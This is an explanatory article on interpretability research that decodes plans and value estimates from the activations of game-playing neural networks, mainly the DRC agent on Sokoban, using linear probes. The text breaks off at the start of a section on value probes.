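# Finding value functions and plans in the activations of game-playing neural networks

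## Agents, games, and what counts as a value or a plan

A game-playing neural network turns a description of a position into a move through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. The way the network computes these numbers comes from training, and no programmer wrote or labelled them. Interpretability research studies them to find out how the network chooses its moves. Some of this research looks for plans and values, which are familiar from ordinary game programs. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions that the program represents before carrying them out, and a value is an estimate of how much reward is still to come. A chess engine computes both in code that anyone can read. A network that learned by trial and error may compute neither, or may compute something similar in a form that is hard to recognise.

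Researchers have made the most progress with a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. They are partly motivated by safety. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out that a network that reasons towards a goal may have learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and that detecting this could depend on knowing how the network represents goals and plans.

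### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action is its policy; here the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each move. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on:

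G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

In a corridor of four squares with a wall at each end, the agent stands on the leftmost square, followed by a box, an empty square and a target. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, putting the box on the target adds 1, finishing the puzzle adds 10, and γ is 0.97. Under the policy "always move right", the first push gives −0.1 and the second gives −0.1 + 1 + 10 = 10.9, so V of the starting state is −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9, or about 10.47. Q(s, right) is the same number. If the agent tries to go left first, it bumps into the wall and stays where it is, so Q(s, left) is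 −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.47, about 10.06. If the policy is instead "always move left" and there is no time limit, the agent receives −0.1 at every step forever, and V of the same state falls to −0.1/(1 − 0.97), about −3.33.

So a value always depends on the policy as well as the position. In the example, V gives one number for the position. The agent can't use that number to choose between left and right unless it can also work out which state each move leads to, whereas Q ranks the moves directly.

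### Why a critic does not settle the matter

The networks in question do output a value. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained theirs with an actor-critic method, and later groups copied the set-up. The network has two outputs: the policy (the actor) and an estimate v of the return (the critic). After each move the training algorithm changes the policy's weights in the direction

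(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is the return that the agent went on to collect (in practice partly estimated) and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the move it made. If the return beat the critic's estimate, the move becomes more likely; if it fell short, less likely. In the corridor, a critic that predicted 8 before a return of 10.47 would leave a difference of 2.47 in favour of "right". Subtracting v makes the updates less noisy, and that is the critic's whole job.

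The presence of a critic doesn't prove that a network uses values to pick its moves. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the last hidden layer has 256 units, and two separate linear readouts use them, one to produce the moves and one to produce the critic's value estimate. The critic's output doesn't feed into the moves, so the agent would play exactly the same if the critic were deleted after training.

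By contrast, some programs use value estimates to choose their moves. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Sébastien Racanière and colleagues also built a conventional tree search for Sokoban. They trained a value network on 100 million pairs of a game frame and the return that followed it. The search used this network to rate the positions at the ends of its branches and played the move with the highest Q at the root, so altering the network changes the moves.

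The wiring still allows a value-like quantity in the shared layers to drive the moves, since both readouts draw on the same 256 units and the critic's training errors shape the layers underneath. But the critic could instead rely on features that the moves never depend on. The critic's accuracy cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only the critic's output, not how the network computes its moves.

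### What counts as planning

Traditional definitions of planning require a model of the environment. The agent uses the model to predict the consequences of its actions, then picks the action with the best ones. MuZero, a DeepMind program, does this with a learned model and a tree search. A model-free agent has no built-in or separately trained model, so these definitions exclude it before anyone has examined its network.

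Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, loosened the requirement. On their characterization an agent plans if it

1. forms plans, which are sequences of potential future actions;
2. evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
3. is influenced by the plans when it acts.

The definition requires the agent to predict consequences but doesn't specify how. It covers planning at the moment of decision and is meant to exclude "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy.

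Each condition rules out some agents. An agent could represent its likely future moves in its activations as a by-product and never use them, which would fail the third condition. An agent that planned a straight path from every box to the nearest target, regardless of walls, would fail the second. The second condition is also the hardest to test, because an agent may evaluate plans without leaving a clear trace. Bush and colleagues count it as evidence of evaluation if the agent avoids or improves bad plans, which is a weaker requirement than finding a number attached to each plan.

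Search has a stricter definition than planning. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent that keeps a single plan and repairs it when it runs into a wall might meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning without doing any search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, break a search algorithm into four components:

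- a representation of states;
- a transition model, which gives the state that follows from each action;
- a heuristic, which determines which states to explore next;
- a value function, which determines which plan to choose once the search ends.

The heuristic and the value function are easy to confuse. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, keeps them separate. It explores next whichever state has the smallest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining, but it compares complete paths by their actual lengths. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, mixes them, because it uses the values backed up from earlier exploration both to help direct further exploration and to make the final choice. So if a researcher finds a number in a network that is higher along promising routes, the network could be using it to choose what to compute next, to choose the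 final route, or both.

### Sokoban

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. In the version these researchers use, the playable area is 8×8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it steps into a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. The level ends when every box is on a target or when time runs out, typically after about 120 steps.

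The rewards in Taufeeque and colleagues' version are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 |
| A box goes onto a target | +1 |
| A box comes off a target | −1 |
| All four boxes are on targets | +10 |

Boxes can't be pulled, so some pushes are permanent. A box in a corner can never be moved again. A box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall, so the level is lost if there is no free target beside the wall, perhaps fifty moves before time runs out. A box on a target can also block the only corridor to another target.

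Planning ahead can greatly change an agent's total reward. A level solved in 30 steps, the median length for the training levels, gives a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 before discounting. An agent that takes the nearest +1 but makes the level unsolvable by doing so may end up with 1 − 12 = −11. The immediate reward for the push can be the same in both cases. Even with γ at 0.97, which shrinks a reward 30 steps away to about 40% of its original size, the finishing bonus counts for four times as much as the immediate +1.

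In general, the puzzle is hard for computers too. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the puzzle. Guez and colleagues released Boxoban, a large collection of levels in three grades. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from a generator. The "medium" levels are those that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the 3,332 "hard" levels are those that a stronger network also failed to solve in ten attempts.

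### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues called their architecture the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC (Taufeeque and colleagues write "Repeating"). It is built from standard parts and contains no search procedure or model of Sokoban. Its main unit is the channel, a grid with one number for each square of the board. Each layer stacks 32 channels, so each square has 32 numbers.

Channels influence one another through kernels. A kernel here is a 3×3 block of weights that determines how much a square in one channel receives from the corresponding square and its eight neighbours in another. Here is an invented example with a single non-zero weight, in the position of the left-hand neighbour:

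```
input channel      kernel           output channel
0  0  0            0    0  0        0  0    0
1  0  0            0.8  0  0        0  0.8  0
0  0  0            0    0  0        0  0    0
```

Each output square is 0.8 times the input value to its left. Only the centre square has a nonzero value to its left, so the activation moves one square to the right and shrinks to 0.8. Applying the same kernel again moves it to the right-hand edge and shrinks it to 0.64. The kernel uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so it performs the same operation at every square.

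Most of the research is on DRC(3,3), the variant with three layers that each run three times per move. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, one move goes as follows.

An encoder, made of two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels, turns the picture of the board into 32 channels. These go to all three of the main layers. Each main layer is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional network with a memory. It keeps two stacks of 32 channels, a cell state c and an output h. To update them it computes four more stacks, called gates, by applying 3×3 kernels to the encoded board, to the output of the layer below and to its own previous output. The gates then combine square by square:

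c ← f · c + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The gate f controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, i and j together supply the new content, and o controls how much of the result the layer passes on. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it takes the top layer's output from the previous round.

One pass through all three layers is a tick. After three ticks, or nine layers of computation in sequence, the top layer's output goes to the final block of 256 units, which feeds the policy and the critic. The layers keep their memory between moves, so when the next observation arrives, they start from their state at the end of the last move.

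Each 3×3 kernel reaches only one square away, so a signal can travel at most nine squares per move through these layers. The designers added a shortcut, "pool-and-inject", which takes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a mixture of them back to every square at the next tick. The shortcut can signal that something is active somewhere on the board, but the network has to build a path with a definite shape step by step.

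### Two trained networks

In this literature, "the DRC" refers to two separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues trained one, and Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI in Berkeley, trained the other. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues analyses that same network. Both groups trained on the 900,000 unfiltered levels with a discount of 0.97.

| | Bush agent | FAR.AI agent |
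|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid, a seven-way code for each square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square, outer walls included |
| Actions | four moves, or stay | four moves |
| Training | 250 million transitions | 2.003 billion steps |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Cost per step, as published | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The step penalties in the last row differ, even though FAR.AI followed the original set-up closely. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both report a penalty of 0.01. If the printed figures are right, the FAR.AI agent is penalised ten times as much for each step, which is relevant to its habit of walking in circles, described below. The FAR.AI agent also had about eight times as much training, so a mechanism found in one of the two agents may be missing or less developed in the other.

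### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach and did not examine the network's internals. They asked whether the agent showed three marks of a planner: generalizing to new layouts, learning from limited data, and performing better when given extra time to think.

DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels after a billion training steps. Architectures with built-in planning machinery did worse, including the imagination-augmented agent at 84% in a re-run and a tree-structured network at 57%. The DRC lost only 3.5% of its performance when it was trained on four boxes and tested on seven. A DRC(3,3) trained on just 10,000 levels did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the gap for a smaller version with one layer and one tick was 33.5%. These results are good evidence that the network learned some general procedure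 instead of memorising levels, but they don't show which procedure it learned.

A result about thinking time led researchers to look inside these networks. Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture of the board stayed the same, so the networks received no new information about the puzzle and only ran more ticks. Across five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, performance rose by about 5%. A recurrent network without the grid structure showed no such gain, so having a memory is not enough to produce the benefit.

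Later papers usually quote the gain from extra thinking steps as 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues, in 2025, credit that figure to Guez and colleagues, for a network that receives the first observation ten times. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues give the same 4.7% for six thinking steps, and the benefit declines slightly beyond sixteen. The size of the effect is not in dispute. Bush and colleagues found that their agent also solves more medium and hard levels when given up to five steps to wait.

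In the 2024 paper, the extra time also helped more on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, the failing runs pushed the first box onto its target about four steps too early. This is consistent with an agent that, when short of thinking time, takes the nearest reward and can then no longer reach the rest.

During normal play, the agent gets no extra thinking time, and the FAR.AI network has no "stay" action. Instead, the agent sometimes walks in a small cycle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push does the most damage.

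Researchers ran several tests to see whether the agent's cycles were just dithering. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle of N steps with N steps of standing still, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the walking itself seems to contribute little besides time. They also trained new networks with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. As they reduced that penalty, the networks did nothing more often, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant.

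That last experiment is the most informative, because aimless wandering would not be expected to change with the penalty for standing still. However, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across these networks. The paper describes these rates as similar, but a reader might disagree. It also acknowledges that a minority of the cycles are accidental, and it calls the rest deliberate. The evidence supports that description only in the sense that training rewarded the waiting, and doesn't establish whether the network uses the time to plan.

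### Why behaviour is not enough

Guez and colleagues anticipated the objection that none of this is really planning. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, just because of how it works inside. For someone who only wants good play, it probably shouldn't. But for anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do next, or change it, the inner workings are what matters. Bush and colleagues object that planning-like behaviour could come from complex learned heuristics instead.

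Two hypothetical networks could both produce every behavioural result above. The first traces a route for each box, detects when a route hits a wall, and repairs it before moving. The second has no representation of future moves. It computes a map of dangerous squares, those from which a box can never reach a free target, and combines the map with rules of thumb about which box to push first. The second network would generalize to new layouts, because walls and corners work the same way everywhere. It would also gain from thinking steps, because the danger map spreads outwards from walls and corners a square or so at a time and so improves with more ticks. Training could well lead it to pace, since an early push based on a half-finished map is risky.

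An agent that plans ahead, unlike one that doesn't, has something in its activations before move one that already specifies move ten, and changing it should change move ten. A researcher can check whether the starting activations contain information about later moves by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the moves from those activations.

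## Linear probes that decode plans

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the finished network on many levels, saves the activations, and labels them with what the probe should predict, such as which way the agent will next push a box. The researcher then fits the probe to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe predicts well on levels it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about the labels.

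Researchers keep these probes simple so that the probes don't solve the puzzle themselves. Every layer of a DRC receives the encoded board, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to solve Sokoban from the activations, and its success would not be evidence that the network had computed a plan. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little of the solving itself.

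### From activations to a prediction

The agent that Bush and colleagues trained has 32 numbers per square in each layer's cell state. Call this list g. The probe has a weight vector w for each class, also 32 numbers long, and the score of class k, called its logit, is the product of the two:

l_k = w_k · g

That is, multiply each activation by the matching weight and add up the results. The class with the highest logit is the probe's prediction. Here is an invented example with four channels and three classes, where g = (2, 0, 1, −1):

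| Class | Weights | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | (0.5, 0, 1, 0) | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| UP | (0, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| NEVER | (−0.5, 0, 0, −1) | −1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0 |

The prediction is LEFT. To fit the weights, logistic regression turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_j)

In the example these are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Suppose the correct label was UP. The update then adds a small multiple of 0.84g to the UP weights, because UP's probability fell short of 1 by 0.84, and subtracts the same small multiple of 0.74g from the LEFT weights and of 0.10g from the NEVER weights. After many such updates, each weight vector points towards the pattern of activations that goes with its class. (This gives the vectors another use, since a researcher can add one to the activations and see whether the agent changes course.)

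### Labels from what the agent does later

Bush and colleagues had to guess what a plan in this network would look like before they could probe for it. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it, and the network is built from kernels that also work locally, so they guessed that the plan would be stored square by square. They defined two concepts, each of which assigns a class to every square of the board:

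- Agent Approach Direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto the square.
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves the square.

Both have the same five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT, and NEVER for squares where the event doesn't happen again before the episode ends.

On the small board below, A is the agent, B a box and T a target, with walls all round. Suppose the agent solves it by moving right, right, down, right, up. The two pushes to the right take the box to the right-hand edge. The agent then walks round underneath and pushes the box up onto the target. The labels at the start of the episode are:

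```
board           Agent Approach     Box Push
.  .  .  T      .  .  .  .         .  .  .  .
A  B  .  .      .  →  →  ↑         .  →  →  ↑
.  .  .  .      .  .  ↓  →         .  .  .  .
```

A dot in the two right-hand grids stands for NEVER. The grids differ on the two squares where the agent walks without pushing anything. After the first move, the square where the box started changes to NEVER in both grids, because neither the agent nor a box will be there again.

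The board alone doesn't determine these labels. From the same starting board, the agent could also have gone underneath the box, pushed it up to the top row, walked round to the left and pushed it along to the target. The Box Push label of the box's first square would then be UP instead of RIGHT. A researcher can fill in the labels only after watching the whole episode, so a probe that predicts them from the first few activations is predicting the agent's behaviour.

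### What the probes found

For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained a 1x1 probe, which uses only the 32 activations at the square in question, and a 3x3 probe, which also uses the activations at the eight surrounding squares. With five classes, the 1x1 probe has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters and the 3x3 probe has 1,440. They collected training data from 3,000 episodes, about 106,600 moves with 64 labelled squares each, and test data from 1,000 episodes on separate levels. They trained each probe five times from different random starting weights, and the scores barely changed between runs.

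The baseline probes have the same shape but take as input the raw observation, which encodes the contents of each square as one of seven types. Their performance shows how well a linear probe can predict the labels from the board alone.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here, as most squares are NEVER and a probe that always answered NEVER would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For one class, F1 combines precision P (the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall R (the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds):

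F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the five classes equally, so the four directions count for four fifths of the score however rare they are. The 1x1 baseline for box pushes scores 0.96 on NEVER but zero on three of the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.25.

Averaging the published scores for each class gives these results:

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
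|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 baseline is very weak. It receives one of seven codes, so it can give at most seven different answers and must treat all empty floor squares alike. The 3x3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the probes on activations still beat it by more than 0.4. This is strong evidence that the network has computed something about its future moves that isn't already on the surface of the board. (Other controls, such as training a probe on meaningless labels, test how much a probe can learn by itself.)

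Widening the probe from one square to nine roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds much less to the probes on activations. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores its plan for a square at that square's own position in the grid. They also tried 5x5 and 7x7 probes, again with little gain. Their conclusion seems right, but they call the improvement "minimal", which fits layer 2 better than the other layers. For box pushes in layer 3, the wider probe cuts the shortfall from a perfect score from 0.13 to 0.06, so some of the information about a square may be stored at neighboring positions. In the FAR.AI network, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel that marks each target one square away from its position, and a similar offset in the Bush agent would produce this pattern.

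### A map of arrows, with no timetable

Bush and colleagues also probed for other concepts to test their choice. Probing only for whether the agent or a box will use a square, without the direction, raised the scores only mildly, so the network does seem to represent the directions. They also reversed the concepts, probing for the direction in which the agent leaves a square and a box arrives on one. With 1x1 probes, this lowered the scores moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes. That fits the rules of the game, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it, so a single arrow at that square describes both events.

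Bush and colleagues then tested for a different kind of plan, an ordered list of moves. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes used a layer's entire cell state and had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, but they only slightly outperformed their baseline. Bush and colleagues regard this as falsifying the hypothesis that the agent plans by representing a sequence of actions, but the result is evidence only against a sequence that is represented linearly.

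The decoded plan resembles a map covered in arrows. Where the arrows form a single path, the sequence of moves is easy to recover, but with four boxes to deliver, they don't specify which box comes first. Taufeeque and colleagues note that their own probe has the same limitation, since a complete plan also needs the order of the boxes and the agent's walk from one to the next. They trained separate probes for the next box the agent will push and the next target it will fill. These reached F1 scores of 74.2% and 54.3%, respectively, so information about the order is present but harder to decode.

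When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows for whole boards, the arrows mostly joined into paths, and the paths mostly led from particular boxes to particular targets. The plans often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, even in examples that the researchers had selected because at least one layer had a correct plan. Box routes had far fewer mistakes than the agent's route, whose errors were mostly in stretches where the agent wasn't pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the box routes first and then the agent's moves between pushes.

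### How the plan changes from tick to tick

Researchers can watch a plan form by applying a probe at every tick. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, giving the network 15 ticks before its first move, and decoded both concepts after each tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. A shorter forecast can't alone explain the rise, because the agent was standing still and the moves the probe had to predict came no closer during the test.

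The score directly measures how well the decoded plan agrees with what the agent goes on to do. Bush and colleagues interpret it as the quality of the plan, but it would rise in the same way if the network settled more firmly on a route that could not solve the level. The evidence that the plan improves depends on both the score and the behavioural result that the agent solves more levels after the same five steps.

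Taufeeque and colleagues found the same increase in their network and also measured the length of the plan, by following the chain of decoded arrows from each box. The chains grew over the thinking steps. They then used the probe to examine the small cycles that their agent sometimes walks near the start of a level. On hard levels they compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point of other episodes:

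| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the decoded plan (cycles: at the start) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Change in F1 per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent thus tends to start pacing when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves about 60% faster than usual. This is evidence that something plan-like develops while the agent walks in circles, which behaviour alone couldn't show. But the comparison matches steps by time and not by the state of the plan. A poor plan has more room to improve than a good one, so some of the extra speed could come from the plan's poor starting state rather than from the pacing.

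Bush and colleagues used levels with corridors to relate ticks to distance. Each level has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor and another target in its entrance. A second box starts beside the entrance target, with the agent next to it. Pushing this box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. They built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths (2, 6, 10 and 14 squares). To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively. Four more squares therefore required about one more step, or three ticks, as one would expect if a path grew by a square or slightly more per tick.

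These success rates don't rule out the network from the previous section that has no plan and only spreads a map of dangerous squares, because its warnings would also take longer to travel down a longer corridor. The decoded plans are more informative. In the examples from the longest corridors, the agent at first planned to push the nearby box onto the entrance target. Over the thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the arrow at the nearby box changed, and the agent now planned to push that box out of the way.

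### Signs of search

In the decoded box routes, Bush and colleagues saw paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. Several paths could grow within the same tick, and the researchers describe the process as resembling "parallelized bidirectional search". Bidirectional search works from the start and the goal at once, which can greatly reduce the work needed. It suits Sokoban unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious starting points. Standard planning algorithms extend one position at a time, whereas a kernel acts on every square of the board at once.

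The network also dropped routes. In one level, the decoded plan initially sent a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. By the fifth tick, it sent the lower box to a different target.

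The network also formed routes on altered levels, including boards with five or six boxes and even boards with no agent, although on some of these the finished plan later faded for unexplained reasons. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, a new route formed in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to it in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

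These observations about search are all qualitative. The paper gives five examples of each pattern, on levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, and doesn't count how often each pattern occurs in ordinary play. The rise in F1 over ticks and the corridor success rates are measured over many levels, but they show that plans improve with computation, and several procedures besides search could produce that improvement.

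A route's disappearance also doesn't show that the network evaluated it. A route could vanish because the network predicts that following it would lose the level, or because a local rule erases arrows that run into an obstacle. Only the first clearly meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that the agent predict consequences, but the decoded arrows could look the same in both cases. Taufeeque and colleagues, who use a stricter definition of search, also saw their network revise its plans, but found no sign that it held several complete plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. They conclude, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense.

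They also describe a level on which their agent never resolves a conflict between two boxes. It puts one box on a target, takes it off, puts the other box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. Such failures are rare, but they suggest that the reassignments Bush and colleagues observed do not come from a general procedure that checks every plan for conflicts.

### The plan and the benefit of thinking time during training

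If the decoded plan makes extra thinking time useful, the plan and the benefit from extra time should appear at the same stage of training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million. The labels depend on the agent's behavior, which changes as it learns, so they collected new data and trained new probes for each copy. They then counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when it had to stand still for the first five steps.

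The extra time reliably helped copies with high probe scores but did little for those with low scores. The paper shows this in a scatter plot and calls the correlation strong. The benefit was also related to how much the decoded plan improved between tick 1 and tick 15, which is closer to the quantity of interest. Probe scores rose mostly in the first 50 million transitions and improved slightly over the remaining 200 million.

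This is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost everything about a network improves early in training, so two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. An agent that has barely learned to play also behaves erratically, which lowers the probe score because its future is hard to predict from any activations. All 50 copies also come from a single training run. The result is consistent with the claim that the agent uses its plan. If the benefit from thinking had appeared before the plan, that would have counted against the claim.

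### The FAR.AI probes

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the square-by-square probes to their agent and tested them on the hard Boxoban levels, where taking the nearest reward usually fails. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The probes' input was the cell state and output of all three layers, 192 numbers for each square. They trained the probes with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

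The box probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with the macro F1 scores above, because Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the classes before computing F1 and used harder levels. The agent probe also predicts the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which Bush and colleagues found harder to decode than the direction in which it arrives. This may explain part of the gap between the two probes.

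Taufeeque and colleagues also checked how far ahead the box probe could predict. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This is a long way ahead, since the median training level takes only 30 steps to solve, and only long episodes can contribute to the figure. The check starts from moves that happened, so it ignores arrows for moves that never did. The F1 score penalises those arrows, so it is the better guide to how reliable the whole map is.

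Taufeeque and colleagues also probed for the network's next action. At the last tick before a move, the third layer encodes that action in a form that can be decoded at every square of the board. They trained a probe for each of the four actions, applied it to every square, and combined the results with three shared weights (for the mean, the maximum and the proportion of positive squares) and one bias per action. If each probe uses the layer's 32 outputs, there are 4 × 32 + 3 + 4 = 135 parameters in total. They fitted the combination to match the actions selected by the network's final block of 256 units. On medium levels, it picked the same action as the network 77.9% of the time.

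This agreement alone is weak evidence of planning, since any network must encode its next action somewhere. The original final block accepts only a 10×10 board, but the small replacement works on a board of any size. With the replacement, the convolutional layers solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, some with more than four boxes, without retraining. They also solved 221 of the 486 levels in the same test set that were within the original size. At 77.9% agreement per move, 30 moves in a row would almost never match, so many of the mismatches must be harmless or recoverable. On a series of zig-zag levels, the agent solved every size up to 15×15 but none larger, however many thinking steps it had.

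### Other networks and another game

The DRC's grid of memory cells is well suited to square-by-square probes, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the probes also work on a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory that recomputes everything from the current board at each move. They trained the box probe on activations from all the ResNet's layers together, and it reached an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels. It predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

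A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to form a plan that a probe can decode. In the ResNet, the plan improves from layer to layer within a single pass, mostly in layers 1 to 4, but not from one move to the next. This suggests that the DRC's decoded plans improve over the early moves for some reason other than the progress of the episode, because otherwise the ResNet's plans should improve too.

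The best single layer of the ResNet reached only 63.9%, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan. In the Bush agent, probes work nearly equally well on every layer. The ResNet solves only 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC, though its probe score is about as high. A high probe score shows that behaviour follows the decoded plan, and a network can follow bad plans as consistently as good ones. For a DRC with one layer and one tick per move, the box probe reached 72.3% and was noticeably worse at long range.

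Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in their own ResNet and in DRCs with one and nine ticks per move. They also probed a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small maze game in which the agent collects food and avoids ghosts. They call these probing results preliminary. Mini PacMan is a useful test because it has no equivalent of a box that must follow a fixed route to a target. But both games take place on a grid that the network's layers copy square for square, and the probes rely on that match. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

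### Decoding plans from a language model

A language model's activations belong to positions in a sequence of tokens rather than to squares on a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written out so that each square was exactly one token. The model could see the whole maze, reasoned in writing before each move, and then chose up, down, left or right. The mazes measured from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and ranged from open floor to dense walls.

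The model navigated mazes well but imperfectly. It made a smaller share of optimal moves in larger and denser mazes, while rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a maze contained a key that served no purpose, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The model's plan often differs from the shortest path, so decoding one is a different task from decoding the other.

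Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the model's written reasoning and just after it. They could decode a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and sequences of several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes decoded. The activations from before the reasoning contained more about the layout and about moves further ahead, while those from after it specified the next move more precisely.

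That is almost the reverse of the pattern in Sokoban, where extra computation made the decoded plan longer. This may be because the language model can write its plan down. Once the route is in the text, the model can reread it at the next step and needs only the coming move in its activations. The Sokoban agent can keep a plan only in its memory cells.

The written reasoning also affects how strong each result is as evidence. Arghal and colleagues note that by the end of its reasoning, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the action it is about to take, so a probe applied then may be decoding a decision that is already in the text. A plan decoded before the reasoning starts is better evidence that the model had computed some of its route internally, because there is no such text yet. The probe must still be too simple to find the route itself. This is harder to guarantee than in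 Sokoban, because Arghal and colleagues found that the model encodes its map of the maze non-linearly. Decoding that map takes a more flexible probe, which can compute more of the route on its own.

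## Probes that look for value

A decoded plan gives the route that an agent will probably take, but not how much reward the route will bring. Researchers have searched for estimates of reward with much the same tool, a linear probe that turns the activations h into a number instead of a class:

v̂ = w · h + b

The researcher fits w and b so that v̂ comes close to a chosen number y for each training position. The usual score is r², the share of the variation in y that the probe accounts for on new positions:

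r² = 1 − Σ(y − v̂)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts ȳ scores 0. Such a probe is easy to fit, but it's harder than with plans to tell whether a good score means that the network computes a value.

### One number for a whole position

The plan probes predicted 64 labels per move, one for each square, whereas a value probe predicts one. Bush and colleagues' 106,600 training moves therefore supplied 6.8 million plan labels, but would supply only 106,600 values, most of them close to the value one move earlier.

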